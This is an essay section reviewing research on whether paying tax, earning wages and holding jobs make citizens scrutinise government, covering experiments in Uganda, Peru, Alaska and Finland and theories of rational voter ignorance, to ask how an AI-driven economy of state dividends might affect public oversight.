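Most tax revenue worldwide now comes from indirect taxes, such as value-added tax, which can be less noticeable because a shop collects them as part of the price. *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these taxes have the same effect as a tax on income. In laboratory games in Uganda, both kinds made people more willing to pay to punish a leader, as long as both were equally visible. When the researchers made the indirect tax harder to see, its effect shrank significantly, and people felt less loss and less ownership.

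The same study compared 195 countries between 1980 and 2018. Greater reliance on direct taxes was associated with less corruption, but indirect taxes made little difference. Such a comparison can't show which came first, since honest governments may find income tax easier to collect. De la Cuesta and colleagues accept that people notice a new indirect tax, and there have been protests in several countries when one was introduced. They expect the effect to fade as people get used to the higher price.

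The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would probably be just as hard to notice, so these experiments give little reason to expect it to make people watch how the government spends the money.

### Ownership without tax

If tax makes people watch a government mainly by giving them a sense of ownership, a government or campaign group might be able to create that feeling without taxing anyone. Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Public Resources and Accountability*, review attempts by de la Cuesta and his co-authors to do this in Ghana and Uganda. In laboratory games, stronger feelings of ownership made people more willing to punish leaders over their spending. In a national survey in Uganda, the researchers also increased people's sense of ownership, but people in the full sample did not act on it.

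Making people feel that they owned oil money also took a lot of effort. Interviewers told them how much had come in, what an equal share would be for their village and for themselves, and what it could buy, then asked them to plan how to spend it. Even this worked only on heads of households. Telling people only that the oil belonged to everyone in the country had no effect, even in the laboratory.

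Alvarado and colleagues ran an experiment in Peru, where the central government passes part of its mining revenue to local councils. Officials there already describe the money as compensation for minerals that belong to all Peruvians. In February 2024 interviewers questioned 1,950 people in districts where local taxes and mining brought in similar sums, so the interviewers could truthfully say that the same amount came from either source. Some people also heard a message about ownership, either that villagers like them had paid the taxes or that the mining money was meant to compensate them.

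People felt slightly more ownership of tax money than of mining money, a difference of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 3. The message slightly increased this feeling for tax money but had no measurable effect on it for mining money. It worked only on people who knew they paid at least two taxes. Among those who had heard no message, 42% said they had paid no taxes in the past year.

The ownership message about taxes did not increase demands for accountability overall. People who heard it and said they felt ownership reported more interest in monitoring the council, by 0.17 standard deviations, which is a small difference. This is weak evidence because the researchers had not planned the comparison, and people who feel that they own public money may be more interested in politics anyway. The difference was also no longer statistically significant when these people were compared with those who had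 heard only the size of the budget.

The ownership message also did not change how many participants took either of two actions: signing a request for the mayor to hold a public meeting about the budget, or giving up a tenth of their interview fee to send him a postcard. About two thirds of those who had heard no message signed, but only around 12% of all participants paid for the postcard. Among the 65 people who sent postcards after hearing an ownership message, those who had heard about taxes asked for more benefits for themselves or their own community than those who had heard about mining. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people who feel they own public money may be more interested in getting a share of it than in seeing the accounts.

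### From poor districts to rich countries

Almost all of this evidence comes from places where many people pay little direct tax and the state is weak. The signal that Weigel describes would probably matter less in a rich country, where the government already has nearly everyone on file and people learn little about what it can do from another tax bill. Loss aversion should carry over better, because it does not depend on how strong the state is. An online experiment by Ingrid Hoem Sjursen, which Alvarado and colleagues describe, found that tax made people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk more willing to punish a leader, but only when they had earned the money and held it first.

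People might even feel more ownership where they know what they pay in tax. But this varies among people in rich countries. De la Cuesta and colleagues cite figures showing that about 44% of Americans and 43% of Britons paid no income tax. They also cite research in which Americans who paid no income tax hesitated to call themselves taxpayers, even though they paid other taxes.

The most direct evidence from a rich country is a study described in Washington State University's *Higher tax burden, less corruption* (2026). It examined the $10,000 limit that Congress placed in 2017 on the deduction for state and local taxes, which made many Americans feel those taxes more. A 1% higher tax burden was associated with 4.3% fewer corruption convictions the following year. The link was stronger where the opposition party and local journalists watched the government more closely, which fits the idea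 that taxpayers' attention made officials behave better.

But this was not an experiment, and the limit affected people in high-tax areas most. Convictions are also an awkward measure of corruption, because they depend on how hard prosecutors look, and closer scrutiny by citizens could raise the number at first by exposing more crimes. The study adds some support to the idea that tax and scrutiny are linked in rich countries, but it doesn't show whether loss, information or ownership explains the link.

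### If wages and income tax shrink

Loss aversion is the least likely of the three to still apply once people no longer earn wages. Governments could still tax the dividends or basic income people lived on, but Hoem Sjursen's result suggests that taking back unearned money would not have the same effect. If the state deducted the tax before paying the dividend, people would never have had that money to lose.

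Information could still prompt people to watch a government when they pay no tax, and it has the best evidence behind it. The people in Blora who paid no tax became more interested in the budget when they learned, from a researcher working with independent organisations, how little of it went on services. But a government that doesn't need its citizens' money has less reason to tell them such unflattering things, and it can choose what to tell them. In *Tax morale, public goods, and politics*, Sandholtz and Vicente (2026) worked with the city government of Quelimane, Mozambique, to show property owners photographs of roads it had repaired and drains it had dug. The share who said they would probably pay property tax rose from 62% to about 72%, and people became more satisfied with the city government, but their votes in a mock ballot did not change.

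People may also use what they learn about taxes mainly for their own benefit. In *Tax Knowledge in Equilibrium*, Jensen, Kumar and Poensgen (2026) randomly gave property owners and officials in Ghana lessons about tax. Both groups became more engaged in their dealings with each other, but owners also became more aware of legal ways to reduce their bills. In Dallas County, Texas, according to UCLA Anderson Review, homeowners with children in public schools became less inclined to challenge their tax bills once they knew how much of the money went to schools. Neither result shows people checking how officials spend public money.

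A sense of ownership could also survive, since people can feel it without paying. Before their experiment, Alvarado and colleagues surveyed Peruvians and found that in mining districts, people who thought the council relied on windfalls felt more ownership of its budget than those who thought it relied on local revenue. The first group may have imagined a larger budget, which would explain why the experiment found the opposite when the amounts were equal. Years of official language about compensation may also have shaped people's views more than one sentence from an interviewer could. A regular dividend, which is one way to deliberately give people a stake, might strengthen the feeling of ownership further.

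These experiments all added a tax or a message about one, whereas abundance would remove taxes from people who had paid them for most of their lives. Their habits and expectations might last for years. In a rare case of removal, Uganda in 2006 abolished its Graduated Tax, which all adult men had to pay or face jail. Martin reports that local observers commonly believed people then became less engaged with their government. The tax had involved no bargaining, so if engagement did fall, the cause was something else about paying. But the evidence is observers' impressions, and the abolition was not randomised.

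If people no longer paid tax, they could not use it to bargain with the government. Property owners in Kananga could tell the government that they would pay when it dealt with the erosion. People living on a state dividend might know just as much about the budget and be just as sure that the money was theirs, but they would have no payment to withhold.

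## Does living without a job or a wage make people take less part in politics?

People living on a state dividend would have no tax to withhold, but they could still vote, complain and attend meetings. It is uncertain whether they would, because abundance would give them unearned money and leave them without jobs. Research on cash payments gives little reason to think that unearned money makes people drop out of politics. Joblessness looks more likely to do so, but the unemployed people researchers have studied were usually also poor, insecure or ashamed, and people without work in a rich society might be none of these.

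### Alaska's oil cheques

Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly all its residents an equal yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, whether or not they work. In most years the payment has been between about $300 and $2,000. It arrives about a month before the November elections, which makes Alaska a convenient place to study whether unearned money affects voting, but studies there have reached conflicting results.

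The one negative result comes from an older scheme, which paid $100 a month to people aged 65 or over who had lived in Alaska for at least 25 years. Mahdavi (2019), in *Do carbon dividends decrease political participation?*, compared 448 registered voters who joined it around the time of the 1976 election. Officials did not always process applications in the order they arrived, so whether someone's first cheque came just before or just after the election was partly luck. People whose cheque came before the election were 10 to 20 percentage points less likely to vote. Mahdavi suggests that the money let them do something they preferred to voting, such as going hunting or taking a holiday.

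This is a preliminary draft, and Mahdavi's CV of April 2026 lists no journal article reporting the result. The estimates also vary widely. The gap was 10 points across all 448 people, 20 points among the 83 whose payments started closest to the election, and 29 points among the 160 whose payments started within a somewhat wider period. Mahdavi had no record of their voting in earlier elections, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Even if the result is right, it covers only the arrival of a first cheque. Someone who went hunting with the money in 1976 could well have voted in 1978, after two years of regular payments.

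Hannah Loeffler, cited in Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen's *Policy feedback and voter turnout* (2024), studied the later dividend and found the opposite. Loeffler compared the change in Alaska's turnout when the dividend began with the change in the other 49 states and Washington, D.C. Alaska's turnout in 1982 was 8.3 percentage points higher than this comparison predicted. The estimate more than doubled, to 18.2 points, after Loeffler allowed for differences in population, the economy and voter registration rules, so its exact size is not very reliable.

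Only one state introduced a dividend, so anything else that drew Alaskans to the polls in 1982 would look like an effect of the money. That November, they also voted on whether to spend almost $3 billion moving the state capital, and an oil boom was bringing in new residents. The usual calculations tend to understate statistical uncertainty when only one state changes its policy. Loeffler also used survey data on individual voters, in which the effect over longer periods was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for each state's economic conditions.

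Alaska also abolished its income tax in September 1980, a date that Mahdavi gives as a reason for studying an earlier election. Loeffler's "before" elections were those of 1978 and 1980, so Alaskans still paid the tax at the first and had just stopped paying it at the second. The comparison therefore partly measures the combined effect of the dividend and the tax repeal. If paying tax makes people more demanding, as it did in most of the tax experiments, the repeal should have lowered turnout and hidden some of the dividend's effect. But the repeal may have affected turnout in other ways, and one state's history isn't enough to separate the two effects. Still, a government that stopped taxing wages and started paying its citizens is roughly what abundance might bring, and turnout in Alaska did not fall.

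James, Rivera and Smith (2025), in *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout*, used yearly changes in the size of Alaska's dividend to estimate its effect on voting. A dividend 10% larger, or about $190 more, raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points. Most of the increase came from young and poor people. Surveys suggested that larger payments made people less apathetic, and an earlier version, *Cash Transfers and Voter Turnout* (2022), reported little evidence that the money worked by making it easier to get to the polls. However, all Alaskans receive the same dividend in a given year, and the state held only ten elections for governor between 1982 and 2018, so there are few payments to compare, even though hundreds of thousands of people received each one.

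These results conflict less than they appear to, because each study compared something different. Mahdavi compared people who would all soon have the same income but received their first payment at different times. Loeffler compared having a dividend with not having one, and James and colleagues compared large dividends with small ones. The voters differed too. About 80% of the older people who got their first cheque just after the 1976 election had voted in it, which left little room for money to raise turnout. Young and poor Alaskans vote less often, so a payment could raise their turnout more.

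The two positive estimates are also similar in size. Loeffler found that each additional $1,000 raised turnout by 7.6 points in the dividend's first years, and the result from James and colleagues works out at about 7 points per $1,000. Neither rate can hold for much larger sums, because a basic income of $12,000 a year would then raise turnout by more than 80 points.

### Larger payments in the United States

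In a randomised trial run by OpenResearch, non-profit organisations gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Broockman and colleagues found in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* that the money had no effect on political participation or engagement, and that people's political preferences largely stayed the same. The trial was precise enough to rule out an increase in turnout as large as the usual gap between people with higher and lower incomes.

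This is the strongest evidence on the effect of money alone, because the recipients were chosen at random. It suggests that richer people vote more for reasons other than money, such as their education or social circle. It also counts against the old fear that comfort makes people stop caring about politics, at least over three years. But the recipients knew the payments would end, and they lived among people who still had to earn a living.

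Payments to Eastern Cherokee families in North Carolina have lasted much longer. The tribe opened a casino in the 1990s and began sharing part of the profits among its members, without conditions. The payments averaged about $4,700 a year. Researchers were already following local children for a study of mental health, so they could compare Cherokee families with neighbours who received nothing. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018) found that the payments did not change how often parents voted, whatever their previous income, but that children from the poorer families became more likely to vote as adults. In the published version, *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (2020), the effect on children again depended on their family's background.

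The Cherokee results suggest that studies of adults could miss the largest effect of a basic income. Money may do little to change a forty-year-old's voting habits, but it may give her children a more stable home and a better education, which make them more likely to vote later. But the Cherokee children grew up in a country where education still led to jobs. The effect of extra money is harder to predict for children whose schooling has no connection to earning a living.

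The American trial and the Alaskan studies are difficult to reconcile. If $190 brings people to the polls in Alaska, $12,000 a year should have had some effect in the trial. The Alaskan estimates may be too high. Or the dividend may raise turnout more by making people think about their government than by giving them money to spend, since the state pays everyone at the same time, weeks before the election. A gift from a non-profit gives people no particular reason to do that. The Cherokee payments fit neither explanation perfectly, since a whole community received them and parents still voted no more than before. But the tribe made those payments, and the study measured voting in American elections.

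### Money without conditions in Finland

Few Alaskans stopped working because of the state's dividend, so it can't show what happens when people do. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* found that the dividend barely changed how many Alaskans had jobs, although it raised the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. A Finnish experiment came closer to a world where AI does most of the work, because it gave unconditional money to people who had no job.

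In January 2017 Finland replaced the unemployment benefit of 2,000 randomly chosen people with a basic income of €560 a month for two years. This was about what they had received before, but they could keep it even if they found work or stopped looking. The more than 173,000 other people on the benefit stayed under the old rules and could lose money if they did not look for work. Hirvonen and colleagues checked official records to see who had voted.

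In the April 2017 municipal elections, turnout was 36% among people under the old rules and about 3 points higher among those with the basic income. That difference is weak evidence by itself, because electronic voting records covered just 655 of the 2,000 recipients and the result was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers normally use. The effect was clearer among people with a middling chance of voting, whose turnout rose by 6 to 8 points. Turnout did not change among people who almost always or almost never voted. In the 2019 parliamentary election, after the payments had ended, turnout in the middle group was still about 5 points higher. By 2021 the estimate had fallen to about 3 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

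Extra money does not seem to explain the increase. Recipients who found a job received the basic income on top of their wages, while those who stayed unemployed had about as much money as before. Yet turnout rose by 5.4 points among those who spent more than nine months of the year unemployed, and the estimate for people in work was slightly negative. These groups are small, though, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Recipients did not gain much free time either, because they kept looking for work about as hard as everyone else.

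Hirvonen and colleagues think that removing conditions changed how people saw the state. In a telephone survey, recipients expressed more trust in parliament, politicians and other people, and a stronger belief that they could influence society. But only 28% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered the survey, and people who felt well treated may have been more likely to respond. Receiving welfare also carries little stigma in Finland, and a basic income for the unemployed alone might not have the same effect in countries where the stigma is greater.

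If Hirvonen and colleagues are right, two governments could pay jobless people the same amount and have very different effects on how much those people take part in politics. Payments made without checks may bring people closer to politics, while payments that depend on constant checks, which AI would make cheap to carry out, could push them away.

### What losing a job does

Unemployed people vote much less than employed people. In the areas Hirvonen and colleagues studied, 36% of unemployed people voted in 2017, compared with 63% of employed people. But unemployed people are also younger and less educated on average, and many would have voted less often even with a job.

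Among people in the same data who were unemployed at the beginning of 2017, 41% of those who then worked for more than nine months of the year voted, compared with 34% of those who were unemployed for more than nine months. This 7-point gap is only about a quarter of the 27-point gap between employed and unemployed people in general. The figures don't isolate the effect of a job, because people who find work quickly differ from people who don't. Long unemployment may also have discouraged everyone in the group from voting, including those who later found work. Still, a job by itself probably accounts for much less than the full 27 points.

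In *Off to a Bad Start* (2017), Patrick Emmenegger, Paul Marx and Dominik Schraff used a German survey that returns to the same households every year to compare people's political interest before and after they lost a job. They found that unemployment lowered political interest when it came early in adult life but did little to people whose political habits had already formed. This suggests that if AI took over most work, political interest might fall less among the first people to lose their jobs, who would mostly be adults with settled habits, than among their children, who might never have a first job.

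Unemployment may also discourage political participation less when it is widespread. In *Beyond Opportunity Costs* (2020), Erdem Aytaç, Eli Rau and Susan Stokes found that unemployment made Americans less likely to vote, but that the effect was weaker when the unemployment rate was high. They argue that people who lose their jobs in good times tend to blame themselves and withdraw. In bad times, opposition candidates blame the government, and the unemployed become angry enough to vote. If nobody had a job, people would have no need to feel ashamed of not having one. But if they had a comfortable income, they might also lack the anger that led many of the unemployed to vote.

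### Marienthal

The Austrian village of Marienthal depended on a textile factory, and almost everyone there lost their work when it closed during 1929 and 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team that studied the village in the winter of 1931–32. The team collected household budgets, diaries, and club and library records, and timed people walking down the main street.

The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. Library loans fell by about half, even though they had become free. Clubs and the local Social Democratic party lost members. Many people cancelled the party's serious daily newspaper, while a cheaper and more entertaining one kept more of its readers. Men struggled to say what they had done all day. Women had lost their wages too, but they still had homes to run and did not describe their days as empty in the same way.

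Poverty explains part of this. Families were living on relief payments that shrank or ran out, and some did not have enough to eat. People that poor will give up club fees and newspapers whether or not they are still interested in politics. The drop in library use is harder to explain by poverty, because reading had become cheaper and people had more time for it. But hunger and worry can make it hard to concentrate on a book, and the researchers had no similar village with secure incomes for comparison.

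Jahoda later argued that a job gives people more than pay. It organises the day, brings them into contact with people outside the family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them a position in society and makes them do things regularly. A basic income would replace only the pay. This is a plausible reading of Marienthal, but we can't tell from a village in a depression whether people with secure incomes would find these things elsewhere.

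The closure affected nearly every family in the village, so unemployment there was not a private failure, but people still withdrew from public life. This casts doubt on the hope that people will stay interested in it if they lose their jobs together, although sharing the loss may reduce the shame.

### The political skills people learn at work

Jobs also teach skills that are useful in politics. For *Voice and Equality* (1995), Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady held long interviews with about 2,500 Americans, asking whether they had written a letter, joined in decisions at a meeting, planned a meeting or given a presentation at work, at church or in a voluntary organisation. People who did these things more often were also more active in politics. The skills mattered more for demanding activities, such as campaigning or contacting officials, than for voting.

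Causation could run the other way, since confident speakers tend to get jobs that involve giving presentations. Verba and his co-authors adjusted for education and other differences, but a survey can't fully rule this out. The link is still plausible, because a woman who chairs a weekly staff meeting knows how to get an item on an agenda and how to interrupt someone who is avoiding a question, and both skills would help her at a public hearing on the benefits office.

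Work spreads this practice very unevenly. Managers and teachers get a great deal of it, and cleaners and warehouse staff get very little. The loss of jobs would therefore cost many people almost nothing in political skill, while the people who now dominate public meetings would lose their main training ground. Participation might become more equal because the most active people did less. (The loss of professional skill, such as an auditor's ability to recognise a wrong calculation, is a different problem.)

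Churches and clubs could take over some of the training. Verba and his co-authors found that churches gave Americans a more equal chance to practise these skills than workplaces did, because a cleaner can run a church committee as easily as a lawyer can. People also join political activities because somebody asks them, often someone they know through church, work or a club. But such groups don't automatically grow when people have more time, and in Marienthal they shrank.

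### What people do with free time

Americans who lost working hours in the Great Recession did not shift much of that time into public life, which suggests that free time does not lead to political activity. Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis measured where the time went in *Time Use during the Great Recession* (2013), using diaries in which thousands of Americans recorded a whole day. About half of the lost working hours went to leisure, mostly sleep and television, and about 30% went to work around the home, such as cooking and repairs. Looking for a job took between 2 and 6%, and childcare, education and health took up some of the rest.

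These people expected to work again, so they had little reason to build a new life around politics. But the diaries fit other evidence that lack of time isn't what keeps most people out of politics. Hirvonen and colleagues note that in earlier research, how much free time people had mattered less for voting than how their days were scheduled. Someone with a regular routine may find it easier to get to the polling station than someone with an empty week.

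Retired people seem to contradict this, because they have left work but vote more than almost anyone. According to the US Census Bureau, 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted in the 2020 presidential election, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. Turnout rises throughout working life as people settle in one place and get used to voting, and most retirees keep up the habit, so retirement is not the main reason for the gap. Still, the figures show that people can stop earning a wage without losing interest in elections.

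Retirees, unlike most unemployed people, also have an income they regard as theirs by right. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell argued that Social Security, the American state pension, helped to make older people so active in politics. It gave them enough money to take part, a shared interest in what the government did, and organisations that called on them when politicians proposed cuts. Poorer retirees depended on the pension most and were especially active in defending it. This doesn't show whether a dividend would make people guard public funds in the same way, because protecting a payment is a different activity from checking a government's accounts.

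### Unemployment or retirement?

Life under abundance would share some features with each of these situations.

| | Unemployment today | Marienthal, 1931 | Retirement | Abundance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Low, often with conditions | Very low and running out | Usually secure | Depends on the government |
| Who else is without work | A minority | Most of the village | Most people of the same age | Most people |
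| Stigma | Often strong | Probably weaker | Little | Probably little |
| Earlier working life | Short or long | Often long | Usually decades | Long at first, later none |

Governments could make joblessness more like retirement by paying people securely and without conditions. Policy can change this feature more easily than any other in the table, and the Finnish experiment suggests it matters. But the comparison is limited because retirement comes at the end of a working life. A retired nurse has forty years of habits, friends and skills from work, and she believes she has earned her pension. The first people to live under abundance would have much of this too, so their behaviour could look reassuring for decades even if people who had never worked would take less part in politics.

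The grandchildren of people who once had jobs would have no experience of work themselves. In that respect they would resemble the young Germans whose interest in politics suffered when they could not find a first job. But those Germans were failing to do something their society expected of them, and a generation that nobody expected to work might not feel that failure. There is no good evidence on how such a generation would behave, because the few people who now grow up without needing a job are mostly heirs to fortunes. Keynes thought the idle rich of his day had used their freedom badly, but they were a tiny group with unusual privileges, and many of their class went into politics.

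### Voting is only a small part of oversight

Most of these studies measure voting because election officials keep good records of it, but voting is a poor measure of scrutiny. It takes an hour or so every few years, and someone who always votes for the same party counts as much as someone who has read the auditor's report on the benefits office. If a larger dividend brings more Alaskans to the polls, some may be checking what their governor has done, while others may only want a larger dividend. Turnout can also stay high while people pay less attention between elections, when officials make most decisions.

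Public meetings are closer to oversight, because people who attend can question officials and object to particular plans. Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick studied the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in cities and towns around Boston for *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019). Speakers were older than other voters and more likely to be men and homeowners, and most who commented on proposals for new housing opposed them. Many had clearly read the plans and raised detailed objections about traffic, drainage and parking.

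These residents were doing much of what oversight requires, and retirement may have given some of them the time. But they were mostly watching what would be built near their own homes. They would have no such reason to attend if a faulty AI system refused housing benefit to strangers.

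## Why do voters pay so little attention, and would abundance change that?

Even people who live on housing benefit have little reason to study how the benefits office works, because one person's attention seldom changes what a government does. Abundance would give people more time to watch the government and perhaps more to lose. But it would not give a single vote more influence, and if public services ran smoothly, people might find them even easier to ignore.

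### Rational ignorance

The economist Anthony Downs gave the standard explanation of rational ignorance in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957). He assumed that people do something only if they gain more from it than they give up. Political information takes time to find and take in, even when it is free to read. But one vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who studies the parties for a month will almost always get the same government as if they had studied them for a minute. In a book published the same year, Downs wrote that for a great many citizens "rational behavior excludes any investment whatever in political information per se" (quoted in OpenStax's *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections*). Everyone might be better off if all voters were well informed, but a single voter gains little from becoming informed.

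Ignorance also makes influence unequal. Downs reasoned that a government facing fully informed voters would weigh every citizen's preferences equally. When voters are unsure, people with money can use carefully chosen facts to sway other people's votes, so a government that wants to win has to listen to the persuaders. If a few firms owned most of the productive AI, they could afford a lot of this persuasion.

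People do learn some politics without trying. *Electoral Competition with Rationally Inattentive Voters* (Matějka and Tabellini, 2021) credits Downs with the view that people pick up political information as a by-product of other activities. It cites a model in which workers learn how trade protection helps their own industry but are less aware of what it costs them as shoppers. Without jobs, people would lose this source of information. A lorry driver hears about new road rules because they affect his work, and if he no longer drove he would have to look them up. He would also lose his industry's bias, so he might judge transport policy more fairly but know less about it.

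### When is it worth paying attention?

The political scientists Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, turned Downs's reasoning into a condition. A person votes if

*pB* + *D* > *C*

| Letter | Meaning | What abundance might do to it |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | The chance that one person's vote decides the result | Very little |
| *B* | How much better off she would be if the better side won | Raise it if she depends on the state for everything, or hide it if services run smoothly |
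| *D* | The satisfaction of doing her duty as a citizen | Raise or lower it |
| *C* | The time and effort involved | Lower it by freeing time, or raise it by giving her better things to do |

The same arithmetic applies to reading about politics. Suppose a woman has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding an election, and the better party would leave her $10,000 better off. Then *pB* is one cent. If reading the parties' plans for the benefits office takes time she values at $20, she is $19.99 better off not reading them. The better party would have to be worth $20 million to her before the reading was worth her time.

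Even one cent is too high, because reading helps her only if it changes her vote. A one-in-a-million chance is also generous for a national election. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. A close race raises the odds, but not by enough to matter. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* reports that ignorance was still widespread among American voters in 2000, when a few hundred votes in Florida settled the presidency.

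Edlin, Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007) that the calculation changes if people care about others. If the better party would bring $10,000 to each of 10 million people, and the woman cares about each of them a thousandth as much as about herself, the result is worth $100 million to her. A one-in-a-million chance of deciding it is then worth $100, well above the $20 value of her time. This is a good reason to vote but a weaker reason to read. If reading had only a one-in-ten chance of moving her from the worse party to the better one, it would be worth $10, less than the value of her time. Concern for other people does not depend on having a job, so this motive could survive abundance intact.

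Abundance would not change *p*, the chance that one vote decides an election, because that depends on how many people vote and how close the race is. But the chance of making a difference is much higher outside elections. A claimant who appeals when her claim is refused may well win, and she keeps the money if she does. People would therefore still have good reason to check decisions about themselves, but it would be harder to get them to check decisions about everybody else.

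### More free time and more ways to fill it

Free time should make attention cheaper. Someone who gives up an hour of paid work to read an audit report loses an hour's wage, whereas someone without a job loses only whatever else she would have done with the hour. But people value their leisure too, and the Americans who lost working hours in the Great Recession spent much of the extra time on sleep and television. AI could make entertainment far more attractive, so an hour with the audit report might feel like a bigger sacrifice even to someone with nothing else to do. (AI assistants could also cut the cost, by reading the report for her.)

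In *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Markus Prior studied an earlier improvement in entertainment. When three networks dominated American television, they all showed the news in the early evening, and many people who would have preferred a comedy watched it anyway. Cable television and the internet gave them alternatives. Prior found that people who liked news then learned more about politics, while people who preferred entertainment learned less and became less likely to vote. Because people choose whether to pay for cable, his survey comparisons can't completely separate the effect of more choice from differences between viewers. But they fit the longer trend. Matějka and Tabellini cite Pew Research Center figures showing that Americans on average knew no more about public affairs in 2007 than in the late 1980s, although far more information was available.

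Many people now avoid news on purpose. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey of nearly 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories, 40% said they sometimes or often did so, up from 29% in 2017. The most common reason was that news put them in a worse mood. About a fifth of the avoiders said there was nothing they could do with the information, which is close to Downs's explanation. More free time would not remove either reason. Many avoiders take breaks from the news and then go back to it, however, so the survey doesn't show that 40% of people are uninformed.

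### What people have at stake

A person whose whole income came from the state would have more to lose from bad government than a wage earner would. Judging by Matějka and Tabellini's model, these higher stakes would lead her to watch the government more closely only under certain conditions.

In the model, two candidates choose policies that voters can't see exactly. Learning about the policies more accurately takes more effort, so each voter decides how accurate to be. She already expects certain policies, so she pays most attention where a departure from them would affect her most. The candidates care only about winning, and a promise wins votes only from people who notice it, so candidates favour the voters who pay attention.

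Small groups and people with extreme views therefore get more from candidates than their numbers would suggest. Because candidates could easily neglect them, these voters have good reason to pay attention. Matějka and Tabellini find some support for this in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey in which people with more extreme opinions say they follow politics more closely. But following politics closely might also make people's opinions more extreme.

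In the model, voters mostly watch taxes and payments aimed at their own group, because everyone else opposes these and candidates are likely to set them too low. They pay least attention to general public services and general taxes, since these affect everyone alike and voters expect candidates to get them about right. As a result, candidates spend too little on public services and too much on favours to particular groups.

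Suppose a government under abundance has $5 million to spend. It could give 10,000 former lorry drivers $500 each, or it could pay for better auditing of the benefits software, which would save 10 million people $5 each. The auditing is worth ten times as much in total, but a candidate who wants votes will pay the drivers, because they will notice $500 and hardly anyone will notice $5.

Depending on the state may make people pay more attention to politics. Matějka and Tabellini concluded in a 2017 draft that welfare programmes give poor people more political power, presumably because people with a benefit to lose watch the politicians who control it. The abstract of the published version no longer includes this claim. If the claim is right, a state dividend could make the whole population more attentive in the same way.

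But how closely people watch also depends on whether they expect surprises. An early version of *Electoral Competition with Rationally Inattentive Voters* found that voters pay more attention when they are less certain beforehand. Most people depend completely on their water supply but never read the water company's reports, because their tap water has always been clean. They might pay as little attention to a dividend that had arrived on time every month for ten years. They would probably notice a cut at once, as they would brown water, but they would be much less likely to notice if checks on the system that calculated the payments slowly got worse.

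### Duty and social pressure

Self-interest can't explain why tens of millions of people vote when *pB* is worth a cent or less, so the condition relies heavily on *D*, the sense of duty. But if researchers can assume whatever level of duty would make voting worthwhile, the theory can explain any vote after the fact. Ordeshook acknowledged this worry in 2006, recalling that he and Riker had mainly wanted to show that people respond to how close an election is. *D* is useful only if researchers can change people's sense of duty, or the pressure on them to act on it, and see whether their behaviour changes too.

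For *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008) sent one of four letters to each of 80,000 households before Michigan's August 2006 primary election. Each letter put more pressure on people to vote than the last. They then compared turnout in these households with turnout in households that received no letter.

| Letter | Turnout |
|---|---|
| None | 29.7% |
| A reminder that voting is a civic duty | 31.5% |
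| The reminder, and a notice that researchers would check who voted | 32.2% |
| The reminder, and the household's own voting record | 34.5% |
| The reminder, and the voting records of the household and its neighbours | 37.8% |

Reminding people of their duty to vote raised turnout by less than 2 percentage points, but telling them that their neighbours would find out whether they had voted raised it by about 8. Much of what looks like duty therefore seems to be concern about what other people think. People also disliked the pressure. J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States* reports that many households that received their neighbours' voting records phoned to ask for no more letters.

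Social pressure is harder to apply to oversight than to voting. American election records show who voted, so neighbours can check, but no public record shows who read the auditor's report. A person can satisfy her conscience and her neighbours by voting without learning anything about the candidates, which may be why so many people vote but few can explain what they voted for.

Abundance could strengthen or weaken the sense of duty. People without jobs would no longer have colleagues asking whether they voted. People living on public money might feel they owed the public some attention in return, or they might come to see government as a service that other people provide. Someone who no longer had a job to be proud of might take more pride in being a good citizen. There is little evidence on which of these effects would be largest, but the Michigan results suggest it would depend on whether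 people still had neighbours, clubs or friends who noticed what they did.

### Waiting for an alarm

Citizens may not need to watch all the time if someone warns them when things go wrong. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that the US Congress already worked much like this. Critics had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it spent little time inspecting government agencies' daily work. McCubbins and Schwartz called such inspections "police patrols" and thought Congress sensibly preferred "fire alarms". Congress gave citizens and interest groups the right to examine agencies' decisions, challenge them and complain to the courts or to Congress, and it stepped in when somebody complained. This directed its attention to decisions that had harmed someone, whereas with patrols it would have spent much of its time on harmless ones.

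In that account citizens raise the alarm and politicians respond. In *A New Standard of News Quality* (2003), the political scientist John Zaller had journalists raise the alarm and citizens respond. He argued that citizens can safely ignore routine news as long as journalists make enough noise about the few things that need their attention. Lance Bennett replied that journalists sound the alarm so often, and about so many trivial things, that people can't tell which warnings to take seriously.

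Relying on alarms takes only a few dedicated people, and under abundance more of them than now could spend whole days watching. In a country of 50 million adults, one in a thousand would be 50,000 watchers. But somebody has to notice the harm, gather enough evidence to be believed, and reach people who have both the power and a reason to act.

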